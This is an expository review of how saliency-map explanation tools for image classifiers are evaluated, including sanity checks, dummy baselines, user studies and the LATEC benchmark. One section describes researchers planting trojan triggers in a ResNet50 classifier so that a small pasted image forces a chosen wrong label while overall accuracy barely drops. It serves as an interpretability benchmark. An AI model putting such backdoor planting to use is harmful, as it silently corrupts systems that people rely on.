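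After the top layers were randomized, the signs of the scores from Integrated Gradients and from the gradient multiplied by the input no longer matched the original maps, but their sizes still did to some extent, and the bird remained visible. Both tools multiply by the pixel's value (if Integrated Gradients starts from black), so the input image remains visible in the map. A user who looks only at the heat map's brightness could mistake a map of a random network for a real explanation.

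Even the plain gradient can act as an edge detector in a very simple network. Suppose a row of six pixels has brightness 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. For each pair of neighbours, the network subtracts twice the right pixel from the left one, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Pairs of equal pixels give negative results, so only the third and fourth pixels contribute, and the output is 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7. The gradient is 1 at the third pixel, −2 at the fourth and 0 elsewhere, so it marks the edge even though the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues show this more generally for a network with one convolutional layer. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter outputs are positive, and that pattern is the same throughout an even area but changes at an edge.

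### The objection that the pictures were too easy

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a saliency map may correctly stay the same when a random network replaces the trained one. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, and even a random network responds to the strokes, so correct maps of both networks might mark the digit. Similar maps may therefore result from the choice of pictures rather than a fault in the tool. ImageNet photographs, which often show one object in the middle, could cause the same problem.

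They describe this as confounding, because the task determines both what the network learns and which pictures the test uses. Their corrected measure of how much the network affects the map of a picture x averages over tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S is the map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The last term is the probability that a picture like x comes from task t. The original test amounts to using only one natural task.

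Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which the right map should look different from a random network's. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to a picture of a digit, and trained one network to recognise the added shape and another to recognise the digit. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked the relevant object, and guided backpropagation's maps clearly differed from those of a random network.

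This disproves the blanket claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. It doesn't show that the tool depends on the network enough to be useful on ordinary photographs, where the plain gradient's maps changed but its own barely did. The evidence is also only example maps from two tools, which readers have to judge by eye, and the 2018 paper had shown how misleading such judgments can be. Yona and Greenfeld's other conclusion is more important for rankings. If both tools pass once the pictures are suitable, the test gives no reason to prefer either, though it can still expose a very bad tool.

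### Maps that mean nothing

A simple rival can also test the score. If a faithfulness measure gives a good rank to a map that has nothing to do with the classifier, its ranking of real tools deserves less trust. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, tried this with three "dummy" methods:

- random scores for every pixel
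- a Sobel filter, which is a standard edge detector
- a Gaussian spot in the middle of the picture, the same for every picture

They ranked these alongside nine real tools, including Grad-CAM, RISE and Integrated Gradients, using 14 measures. The tests used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and 2,000 small CIFAR-10 photographs with a third.

Six of the measures are meant to capture faithfulness, so they should have ranked all three dummies near the bottom, but none did so consistently. The deletion score and a version of it that removes whole patches ranked the random map well on ResNet-50. Another measure, which checks how steadily confidence rises as pixels are restored in order of importance, ranked the Gaussian spot first on one dataset and last on another. On VGG-16, the average ranks of all the methods were so close that the measures hardly distinguished them.

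The random map probably did well on deletion because Stassin and colleagues used black as the main replacement value. As with the breast scans, scattered black patches can disrupt a network wherever they fall. The random control in ROAR served the same purpose as this random map. But a random ranking alone isn't enough, because a measure that puts random noise last may still give high scores to edges or a spot in the middle.

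The dummies also show that a tool can score well on the weight test without depending on the network. The Sobel filter and the Gaussian spot fail, as expected, because their maps don't change when the network does. But random noise scores well because it is different every time. A tool therefore deserves little credit just for producing a new map when the weights change. A fairer test would run the tool twice on the same network and check that the two maps agree before scrambling the weights.

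The pointing game depends only on where a map peaks, so it has an even simpler rival: a program that always points at the centre of the picture, where photographers tend to put their subject. Suppose the centre falls on the object in 75% of the pictures. A tool that hits the object 87% of the time gains only 12 points from using the classifier and the picture, and one that scores 76% gains only 1. The same scores would be far more impressive on pictures with small objects near the edges.

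### A trigger with a known location

The strongest test of an edge detector as a rival uses pictures where the cause of the classifier's error is known. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, planted trojans in a ResNet50, like the one in the face-recognition network from the DeepCover paper. They added a trigger picture, 64 pixels on each side, to one in every 3,000 training images, changed those images' labels and trained the network further. Afterwards, adding a smiley face made the network label almost any picture "bullfrog", and adding a clownfish made it output "albatross". The network's overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, so an ordinary test would probably have missed the fault.

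They then ran saliency tools from the Captum library (16 by their count, though the list names only 15) on 100 pictures with a trigger. A good map should mark the trigger. The first version of the paper measured the distance between each map and an ideal one, with 1 on every trigger pixel and 0 elsewhere. Most tools scored better than the edge detector most of the time, but nearly all scored worse than a blank map.

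That result reflects the distance measure more than the tools. The trigger covers 4,096 of 50,176 pixels, or 8.2% of the picture, so a blank map is wrong by 1 on those pixels and has an average distance of 0.082. A map that gives every trigger pixel a 1 and every other pixel 0.1 identifies the trigger perfectly, but its average distance is 0.1 × 0.918, or 0.092, so it scores worse than the blank map. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that a map could be informative without beating the blank one.

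A later version of the paper used the correlation between the map's scores and the trigger's location instead. The map in the example would have a perfect correlation of 1, because adding the same amount to every background pixel doesn't matter. The authors also added a second network, VGG19. The edge detector now looked much stronger. Only Occlusion beat it consistently. Five others did better on average:

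- the plain gradient
- feature ablation
- feature permutation
- LIME
- Shapley value sampling

The appendix charts the margins and describes them as "relatively modest". Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and KernelSHAP are not among the six. Changing the score thus turned the edge detector from a rival that most tools usually beat into one that most struggled to beat, even though the kind of trigger and the library stayed the same.

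Four of the five tools in the list work by altering the input, as Occlusion does. That fits the task, since removing the trigger changes the label. But the task may suit Occlusion in particular, because the trigger is a compact square and Occlusion covers compact areas. The experiments with Sliding Patch and tennis balls showed how much such a tool depends on the match between the patch and the object. Casper and colleagues warn that Occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations of several.

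The settings are a bigger limitation. The team used the tools "off the shelf", so a poor result may reflect the settings and not the method, as with ReX's rivals. This is less of a problem for an edge detector, which has few settings to get wrong. KernelSHAP may again have treated every pixel as a separate feature, and a simple blur might have helped Integrated Gradients, as it did in the grid test on VGG11.

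The trigger's outline is not a perfect answer either, because the network may need only part of the trigger. A map that marked exactly half of the trigger and nothing else would have a correlation of about 0.69, even if the network used only that half. Two of the four triggers also work on only one kind of picture. A green star makes the network label a wallet "orangutan", but should not change the labels of other objects. The network has to detect both the star and the wallet, so a correct map should mark both, but the test counts any mark on the wallet as a mistake. These flaws lower the scores of good tools, but they are unlikely to explain why so many did no better than a program that doesn't use the network.

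*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) later used the benchmark to compare methods that generate pictures or descriptions of an unknown trigger, rather than saliency tools. One reason for the change is that a saliency tool can mark a trigger only in a picture that already contains it. An engineer who has such pictures could look through them and notice that every false "bullfrog" has a smiley face on it.

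### Similar training images

Looking at other pictures turned out to be a serious rival in a study with human users. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 members of the public to judge whether a ResNet-34's label for a picture was right. Half of the participants saw a wide range of ImageNet pictures and half saw breeds of dog. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the network's confidence. Some saw nothing else, and the others also got one of four aids:

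- a Grad-CAM map
- an Extremal map, made by adding up masks of four sizes as its developers recommend
- a heat map from a program that finds the most eye-catching object and ignores the classifier
- the three training images with the same label that were most similar to the picture, as measured by the network's own activations

After some practice, each participant answered 30 questions that counted. Another ten questions with fairly obvious answers served to exclude people who weren't paying attention. The table gives the average accuracy for each group.

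| Aid | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, similar images did best, with a statistically significant lead over Grad-CAM and the object finder, but the three heat maps did not differ significantly from one another. Each group had about 32 people, and individual scores had a standard deviation of around 8 points, so each average has a standard error of nearly 1.5 points. Grad-CAM's advantage of 0.14 points over no map is too small to distinguish from chance. On this task, the object finder's heat map, which does not depend on the classifier, helped people about as much as a heat map meant to explain the classifier.

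Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because a heat map usually marks the main object whether the label is right or wrong. In one example, the network calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, and Grad-CAM highlights the bird. The three similar training images show lorikeets, which have a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks. Participants in every group had already seen three randomly chosen training images of the predicted class before each question, so the benefit came from seeing similar images and not just from seeing examples.

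On the dog images, people did significantly worse with either similar images or Extremal than with the confidence alone. The nearest training images often show a breed almost identical to the right one, and most people can't tell the two apart. Similar images therefore don't help on every dataset, though a study confined to ImageNet would have suggested that they do.

The choice of pictures also matters because two thirds of the labels were wrong. A third of the pictures had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third had tiny alterations designed to make the network fail. A participant who always answered "no" would therefore have scored about 67%, which is better than every group's score on dogs and not far below those on ImageNet. Although participants didn't know the proportions, any aid that made them more suspicious would have raised their scores. Nguyen and colleagues report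 that users of the object finder rejected more labels, while the other aids made people more likely to accept them.

They also estimated accuracy on the pictures a user would normally see, by excluding the altered ones and weighting the rest by how common they are. On ImageNet, people shown the confidence alone reached 84.79%, and those also shown a heat map reached up to 88.77%. A fixed rule that accepted any label with a confidence of at least 0.55 reached 80.79%. Heat maps look more useful here than in the table, but part of the improvement may come from people's greater willingness to accept labels, which raises accuracy when most labels are right. On dogs, people shown the confidence alone or with a heat map did worse than a similar fixed rule, which reached 81.14%, while those shown similar images reached 82.88%.

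A smaller study with 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision also found better results on ImageNet with similar images than with Grad-CAM. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%, and the six who used similar images averaged 76.67%. With so few people, this is only weak evidence that expertise doesn't reverse the result.

### Automatic scores and human performance

Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether automatic scores predict how accurate people are when they see a saliency map. For 150 correctly labelled pictures from each dataset, they compared people's accuracy with three scores: IoU with a box around the object, a hit-or-miss version of IoU, and the pointing game. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM's IoU on ImageNet, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation in accuracy between pictures. The other two scores for Grad-CAM on ImageNet had correlations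 of 0.15 and 0.21. For Extremal, and for Grad-CAM on dogs, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

Some of this weakness is due to noise. Only a few people may have judged a given picture, so their accuracy on it is a rough measure of how helpful the map was. The comparison also covers only scores based on the object's position.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) filled the second gap and reached a partly different conclusion about heat maps. They asked 1,150 participants to predict the classifier's answer instead of judging whether it was right. In each of three rounds, people studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, one tool's maps. They then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without maps. The usefulness score is a group's accuracy divided by that of people who had studied the pictures without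 maps, averaged over the rounds, so a score above 1 is an improvement.

| Map shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |

The classifier in the first task told huskies from wolves by the background. Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad all helped people significantly, while a map of whatever catches the eye did not. This is the clearest case in which a saliency tool beat a rival that ignores the model. The result makes sense because the rival map highlights the animal, while the classifier relies on the snow or grass behind it. In ordinary ImageNet pictures, the network probably relies more often on the object itself, so the two kinds of map are harder to tell apart.

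The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly in the second task, which used leaves from two families that most people don't know. None of the tools helped in the third task, where the classifier often confused two species of fox. Colin and colleagues think this is because a saliency map shows which parts of an image the classifier relies on, but not which features of those parts it uses. Learning that the ears matter is little help if both species have ears in the same place and only the shape differs.

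The study found no sign that a better deletion score makes a tool more useful. If anything, the tools with the best deletion scores helped people least. Six tools on three tasks are too few to establish a negative relationship, but a strong positive one should have been visible. The study didn't include similar training images as a separate aid, so it can't show whether they would have beaten Grad-CAM on the huskies as they did on ImageNet.

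Later evidence is just as mixed. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, of which 47 included a comparison without maps. Of these, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm in at least one condition (a study can count more than once). This count gives small, weak studies as much weight as large ones, and only about half of the 68 reported any statistical analysis. Still, the pattern fits the two experiments above. Maps helped more often when people had to work out what the classifier was doing than when they had to decide what was in the picture. The choice of saliency tool had "surprisingly little impact", which raises doubts about how much effort researchers put into ranking these tools.

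### What a missing rival does to a claim

If a paper reports that its tool had the best insertion score of the four it tested, nothing that somebody tests later can make that false. The same isn't true if the paper reports average ranks, as the developers of DeepFaith did. Suppose tool A beats tool B on two of three measures and they are the only tools tested. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A comes first. Now add C and D, which both fall between B and A on the third measure:

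| Tool | Measure 1 | Measure 2 | Measure 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B now comes first, although neither A's nor B's scores have changed. With average ranks, even the order of the tested tools depends on which other tools the comparison includes.

To show that a saliency tool is useful, a study needs to compare it not only with other saliency tools but also with what the user would do without it, such as relying on the classifier's confidence or looking at similar pictures. Chockler and colleagues make no such comparison, so a doctor can't learn from their results whether to use ReX at all. Showing that a map reflects the network requires a comparison with a method that ignores the network, such as an edge detector. They could easily have run one on the red panda pictures, where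 the pasted animal may well have stood out from its surroundings.

"State of the art" is the hardest claim to support, because any strong tool missing from the comparison could refute it. Simple tools matter too. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) reports that DeepSHAP, which has attractive theoretical properties, doesn't necessarily outperform tools that need much less computation. It also finds that results on one dataset need not hold on another, so a rival dropped after a poor result on ImageNet might have won on medical scans. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps looked too noisy to help, but the first two were among the three tools that significantly helped people with the leaves.

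## LATEC: 17 methods scored by 20 metrics

One response to missing rivals and doubtful metrics is to test more tools with more metrics. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) reviewed 18 earlier evaluations, none of which covered more than 11 tools or more than four metrics (not counting metric variants). Some of these studies rated Grad-CAM highly and others rated it poorly. Klein and colleagues then built LATEC, a benchmark that scores 17 tools with 20 metrics.

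LATEC covers images, volumes and point clouds, with three datasets for each. The images are ImageNet photographs, retinal scans and aerial photographs. The volumes are three-dimensional medical scans of adrenal glands, blood vessels and other organs. The point clouds represent faces and everyday objects as sets of points in space. Every dataset comes with two convolutional networks and a transformer.

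Three of the 17 tools use a transformer's attention, so they can't explain a convolutional network, and LATEC doesn't use Grad-CAM or its variants ScoreCAM and Grad-CAM++ on point clouds. That leaves 3 × (14 + 14 + 17) = 135 pairings of a tool with a trained network for images, 135 for volumes and 3 × (11 + 11 + 14) = 108 for point clouds. With 20 metrics for each of these 378 pairings, LATEC has 7,560 combinations.

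Eleven of the metrics, including deletion, insertion and ROAD, are meant to measure faithfulness. Six measure robustness, or how little a map changes when the input changes slightly. Three measure complexity, or how few pixels carry most of the map's total. Only the faithfulness metrics are meant to test whether a map is right. For example, the Gaussian spot that Stassin and colleagues used as a dummy is perfectly robust because it never changes.

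### From scores to ranks

LATEC turns the raw scores into a ranking in five steps:

1. Score 50 inputs for every combination and put the scores on a common scale.
2. Take the median of the 50 scores.
3. For each kind of input, average the medians over the datasets and networks.
4. Rank the tools on each metric separately.
5. Calculate the mean, median and standard deviation of each tool's ranks over the metrics in a group.

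On images, for example, the faithfulness metrics rank Expected Gradients (also called GradientSHAP) 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 11, with a mean of 5.9 and a standard deviation of 3.4. The table shows some of the image ranks for seven tools. DeepLIFT SHAP adapts DeepLIFT to approximate Shapley values, and LRP Attention combines a transformer's attention with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Sufficiency here measures whether inputs with similar maps get the same label.

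| Tool | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD | Sufficiency | Mean of all 11 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 2 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| LRP Attention | 4 | 6 | 1 | 17 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 11 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| LRP | 14 | 11 | 16 | 1 | 12.5 | 4.0 |
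| LIME | 17 | 17 | 10 | 9 | 14.7 | 2.9 |

Eight different methods rank first on at least one of the eleven faithfulness metrics. Integrated Gradients and LRP Attention have the same mean rank, but Integrated Gradients usually ranks in the middle, while LRP Attention ranks first on three metrics and 16th or 17th on three others.

### The case for Expected Gradients

Klein and colleagues conclude that Expected Gradients is consistently among the best tools for faithfulness and robustness, and they recommend trying it first. None of the 18 studies they reviewed had tested it, so any tool those studies ranked best had not been compared with Expected Gradients in them.

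The main results are less one-sided. DeepLIFT SHAP beats Expected Gradients on image faithfulness in the table, but Expected Gradients ranks first in the separate tables for the convolutional networks and the transformer. A tool can lead on both and still lose overall because LATEC averages the scores before ranking them, so one large difference can outweigh several small ones. On point clouds, Expected Gradients ranks eighth of 14 for both faithfulness and robustness, and last of 11 for faithfulness on the convolutional networks alone.

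The volume results appear to contain an error. Three of the faithfulness metrics produce the same ranking of the 17 tools, and most of the ranks follow the order in which the table lists the tools. The paper doesn't mention this pattern, which tied or missing scores could have caused if the software filled in the ranks by position. Without these three metrics, Expected Gradients moves from fourth place to second, behind DeepLIFT, and LRP Attention falls from second to ninth.

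LATEC leaves out RISE and Extremal, which had been available for years, as well as ReX and its predecessors. It also has no random map or edge detector, so its ranks can't show whether the best tool beats chance. Expected Gradients was not quite as neglected as the review suggests. Casper and colleagues had tested it under its other name in 2023, and on average it did not beat their edge detector.

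In the 2026 tables by Chockler and colleagues, GradientSHAP comes first of nine tools on deletion but sixth on insertion and seventh on explanation size, using ResNet50 on the Photobombing pictures. In LATEC, it comes first on insertion and fourth on deletion. Six tools appear in both studies, and the rank correlation between their two insertion orders is −0.14, so neither order predicts the other. LIME is second of nine on the Photobombing pictures and last of 17 in LATEC.

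The two studies used different pictures and networks, and they may also have measured different things. LATEC's appendix describes insertion as the correlation between the pixels' scores and the changes in the prediction as the pixels are added back, while Chockler and colleagues report the area under the confidence curve.

### How often the metrics agreed

Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics in each group gave a tool more similar ranks than chance would. For every dataset and network, they compared the variance of the tool's ranks with the variance of random ranks. They set the threshold so that random ranks passed about 10% of the time. For some of the tools, the table gives the share of image tests passed. The overall figure weights each group by its number of metrics.

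| Tool | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0% | 33% | 100% | 27% |
| Input × gradient | 22% | 0% | 100% | 26% |
| ScoreCAM | 11% | 22% | 100% | 28% |
| DeepLIFT | 22% | 0% | 100% | 26% |
| Expected Gradients | 100% | 33% | 100% | 77% |
| KernelSHAP | 78% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Average of all 17 | 44% | 40% | 100% | 51% |

For the first four tools, the metrics agreed more than chance would predict in only about 27% of cases. The three complexity metrics inflate this figure because they always agree, which adds 15 percentage points to every tool's total. Without them, the figure for the four tools falls to between 12% and 15%, hardly more than random ranks would produce.

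A failed test doesn't prove that the ranks are random, because six or eleven ranks are too few to reveal moderate agreement. But the average spread is also large. On ResNet50, the faithfulness ranks have an average standard deviation of 3.35, compared with about 4.0 for random ranks among 14 tools.

The complexity metrics agree so well partly because they share a fault. One measures how unequal the scores in a map are, another counts the scores above a threshold, and the third calculates the entropy

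−Σ p ln p

where p is a pixel's share of the map's total. If a map spreads its total evenly over n pixels, the entropy is ln n. None of the three metrics uses the pixels' positions, so shuffling the pixels of a map would leave its score unchanged.

The complexity metrics penalise smooth maps. Suppose a tool marks one cell of a 14 × 14 grid and stretches the grid to 224 × 224 pixels. If the cell becomes an even patch of 256 pixels, the map's entropy is 5.5. A map of 200 specks scattered over the picture has an entropy of 5.3 and counts as simpler, although most people would find the single patch easier to understand. Klein and colleagues noticed that Grad-CAM and the attention tools ranked as complex even though their maps looked tidier than most, and advise caution with these metrics. Expected Gradients comes last on all three for images.

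### Settings chosen by eye

Klein and colleagues chose each tool's settings by looking at its maps, not its scores. This avoids inflating scores by keeping the highest-scoring configuration, but it favors settings that produce attractive maps, which may not be faithful. The main text reports tuning for each dataset, but according to the appendix, the team looked at five inputs from each dataset and settled on one configuration for each kind of input, because the settings transferred well.

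The settings for LIME and KernelSHAP are a serious problem. Both methods had only ten samples per input to score the 196 patches of each image, as in the tests of DeepFaith. They have the worst mean ranks for image faithfulness, and Klein and colleagues advise against using them on high-dimensional inputs. With so few samples, the results are little evidence against either method. KernelSHAP's high agreement score may only mean that its maps were so bad that most of the metrics gave them poor scores.

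On point clouds, LIME has the best mean rank for faithfulness, even though it treats each of 1,024 points as a separate feature and again uses ten samples. Ten samples can hardly identify the important points among a thousand, so this result casts doubt on the metrics as well as on the settings.

The main text mentions a check on the settings of the five best tools, but the appendix describes it for only three, Expected Gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Klein and colleagues tried three configurations of each on ImageNet. Most scores didn't change significantly, although the amount of noise added in Expected Gradients significantly affected its robustness and complexity scores. These results are reassuring for the three tools on photographs. But the check doesn't cover LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion, whose results depend heavily on the number of samples or the size of the patches,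 and it doesn't test whether any tool would change rank.

The team tuned the metrics too, adjusting a metric's settings when the published ones gave nearly the same scores to all tools. The width of the blur in the insertion test, for example, ranges from 5 for ImageNet to 120 for the retinal scans. They finished these adjustments before looking at the ranks, so they weren't choosing settings to favor a particular tool. Still, similar scores may mean that the tools are about equally good, and settings chosen to separate them could exaggerate small differences.

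### Why the metrics disagree

A metric can favour a tool that works in a similar way. The tool Occlusion and the metric region perturbation both cover square regions of the picture, and region perturbation ranks Occlusion third on images. Deletion, insertion and pixel flipping, which alter much smaller groups of pixels, rank it between 12th and 16th.

Metrics can also measure different things under the same name. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues studied this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), using four tools and an edge detector on a network trained on CIFAR-10. One of their metrics removes pixels in ranked order and averages the fall in confidence. Another removes each pixel on its own and correlates the fall with the pixel's score. Suppose either of two pixels is enough for the label. Removing just one changes nothing, so the correlation counts both as unimportant. Removing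 both causes a large fall, so the first metric gives a high score to a map that ranks them first.

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed three checks from psychological testing. They used Krippendorff's alpha to compare the rankings from different images, then measured whether the tools' scores rise and fall together from image to image and whether two metrics give similar scores to the same maps. They concluded that the metrics could be unreliable for individual maps and were not measuring the same underlying quantity.

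The check on whether scores rise and fall together is less useful for ranking tools, because the correlation would be high even if a score depended mostly on the picture and hardly at all on the map. Fresz and colleagues also use this check, and treat a high correlation as a sign of reliability.

*Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) tries to raise alpha by changing how the classifier is trained. Even if this makes the rankings more consistent, they may not apply to classifiers trained in the usual way.

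LATEC takes the median score over the 50 inputs before it ranks the tools, so it can't show disagreement between images. Its standard deviations measure disagreement between metrics, not how much the ranks would change with another 50 inputs, which matters when two tools have similar scores.

### Faithfulness as an incomplete requirement

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement is not measurement error. An explanation is faithful, they say, if its claim about the model is correct, but a saliency map doesn't come with a definite claim. The map could mean that the label depends on the marked pixels, that those pixels are enough for the label, or that the scores predict how much the output will change, and each of these claims needs a different test.

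They describe a faithfulness metric by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Deletion and insertion, for example, use different altered inputs and count opposite responses as favourable, but both average the results. They reconstruct eight metrics in this way and show that each reconstruction ranks explanations exactly as the original metric does.

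If they are right, the evaluator has to decide what the explanation is for, rather than just look for the most accurate metric. Their example is American credit law, which requires lenders to state the principal reasons for refusing an application. Official guidance allows lenders to identify these reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed.

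Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for income and 30 for credit history. Applicants who just passed average 35 and 40, so income is the larger shortfall (15 points against 10). All applicants average 40 and 55, so credit history is the larger shortfall (25 against 20). Both answers describe the same scoring model correctly. Comparing applicants with those who just passed seems reasonable, because one purpose of the notice is to help people improve their applications.

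This account explains the conflict between deletion and insertion well, but it helps less with choices that no intended use would settle. A doctor may know whether to ask what the diagnosis depends on, but not whether the test should remove patches of 14 or 18 pixels. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as the replacement value, may be technical in one setting and part of the claim in another.

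### What an average rank means

Averaging the ranks from LATEC's eleven faithfulness metrics would cancel some of the noise if the metrics were all noisy measurements of one quantity. But if they measure different things, averaging is more like combining a car's rank for speed with its rank for fuel economy. The result depends on how much weight each property gets, and a driver need not weight them equally.

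LATEC gives each metric in a group the same weight, so a property counts for more if more metrics measure it. Klein and colleagues chose metrics that are common in popular software libraries, which means past programmers' interests partly determine the weights. On images, three of the six robustness metrics rank the tools almost identically. Expected Gradients is first on all three, and sixth, seventh and ninth on the others. Counting the three similar metrics as one would worsen its mean rank from 4.2 to 5.75. It would still come first, but its lead would shrink from 1.3 places to about 0.6.

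Averaging makes even less sense when one metric exists to correct another, as ROAD does for deletion. Klein and colleagues found that ROAD's ranks correlate negatively with those from metrics that change pixels step by step. Evaluators should use ROAD in place of deletion if they think the correction works, and otherwise have little reason to include ROAD.

The winner also depends on how the evaluator combines the ranks. On image faithfulness, DeepLIFT SHAP has the best mean rank, LRP Attention has the most first places, and Expected Gradients has the best worst-case rank, never falling below 11th. Somebody who doesn't yet know how they will use the maps might reasonably prefer a tool that is never very bad, which is a better argument for Expected Gradients than its mean rank. Klein and colleagues published every rank alongside the averages, so readers can choose for themselves.

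### Choosing and reporting for a particular use

Klein and colleagues report that rankings usually carry over between datasets and networks as long as the kind of input stays the same. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* applies 14 metrics to eight image datasets of different sizes, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, and recommends a separate benchmark for each use. Averaging may explain part of the disagreement. LATEC compares datasets by each tool's mean rank over many metrics, which can stay similar even when the tool's ranks on individual metrics change a lot.

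A separate benchmark takes more work, but it lets the evaluator choose metrics that fit the purpose. The same study sorts its metrics by the part of the map they test. Deletion tests only the top of the ranking, especially in this study, which stops after removing 15% of the pixels. Starting the removal with the lowest-ranked pixels tests the bottom. Infidelity uses the whole map to check how well the scores predict changes in the output. For example, a program that shows doctors only the brightest spots needs the top of the ranking to be reliable, but errors among the faint pixels hardly matter.

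In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for papers that report or rely on attributions. It asks authors to state the assumptions behind their maps, which the survey groups into five choices:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- which reference input to compare with
- which path to follow from the reference to the actual input
- which altered inputs count as close to the original
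- which rule divides the output among the parts of the network

Klein and colleagues already report much of this information in LATEC's appendix, including the reference value for Integrated Gradients, the sample counts for LIME and Expected Gradients, and the different propagation rules that LRP used on convolutional networks and transformers. But the paper advises against LIME many pages earlier, without mentioning that LIME was run with ten samples. A checklist would be more useful if it required authors to state such settings next to the conclusions that depend on them.
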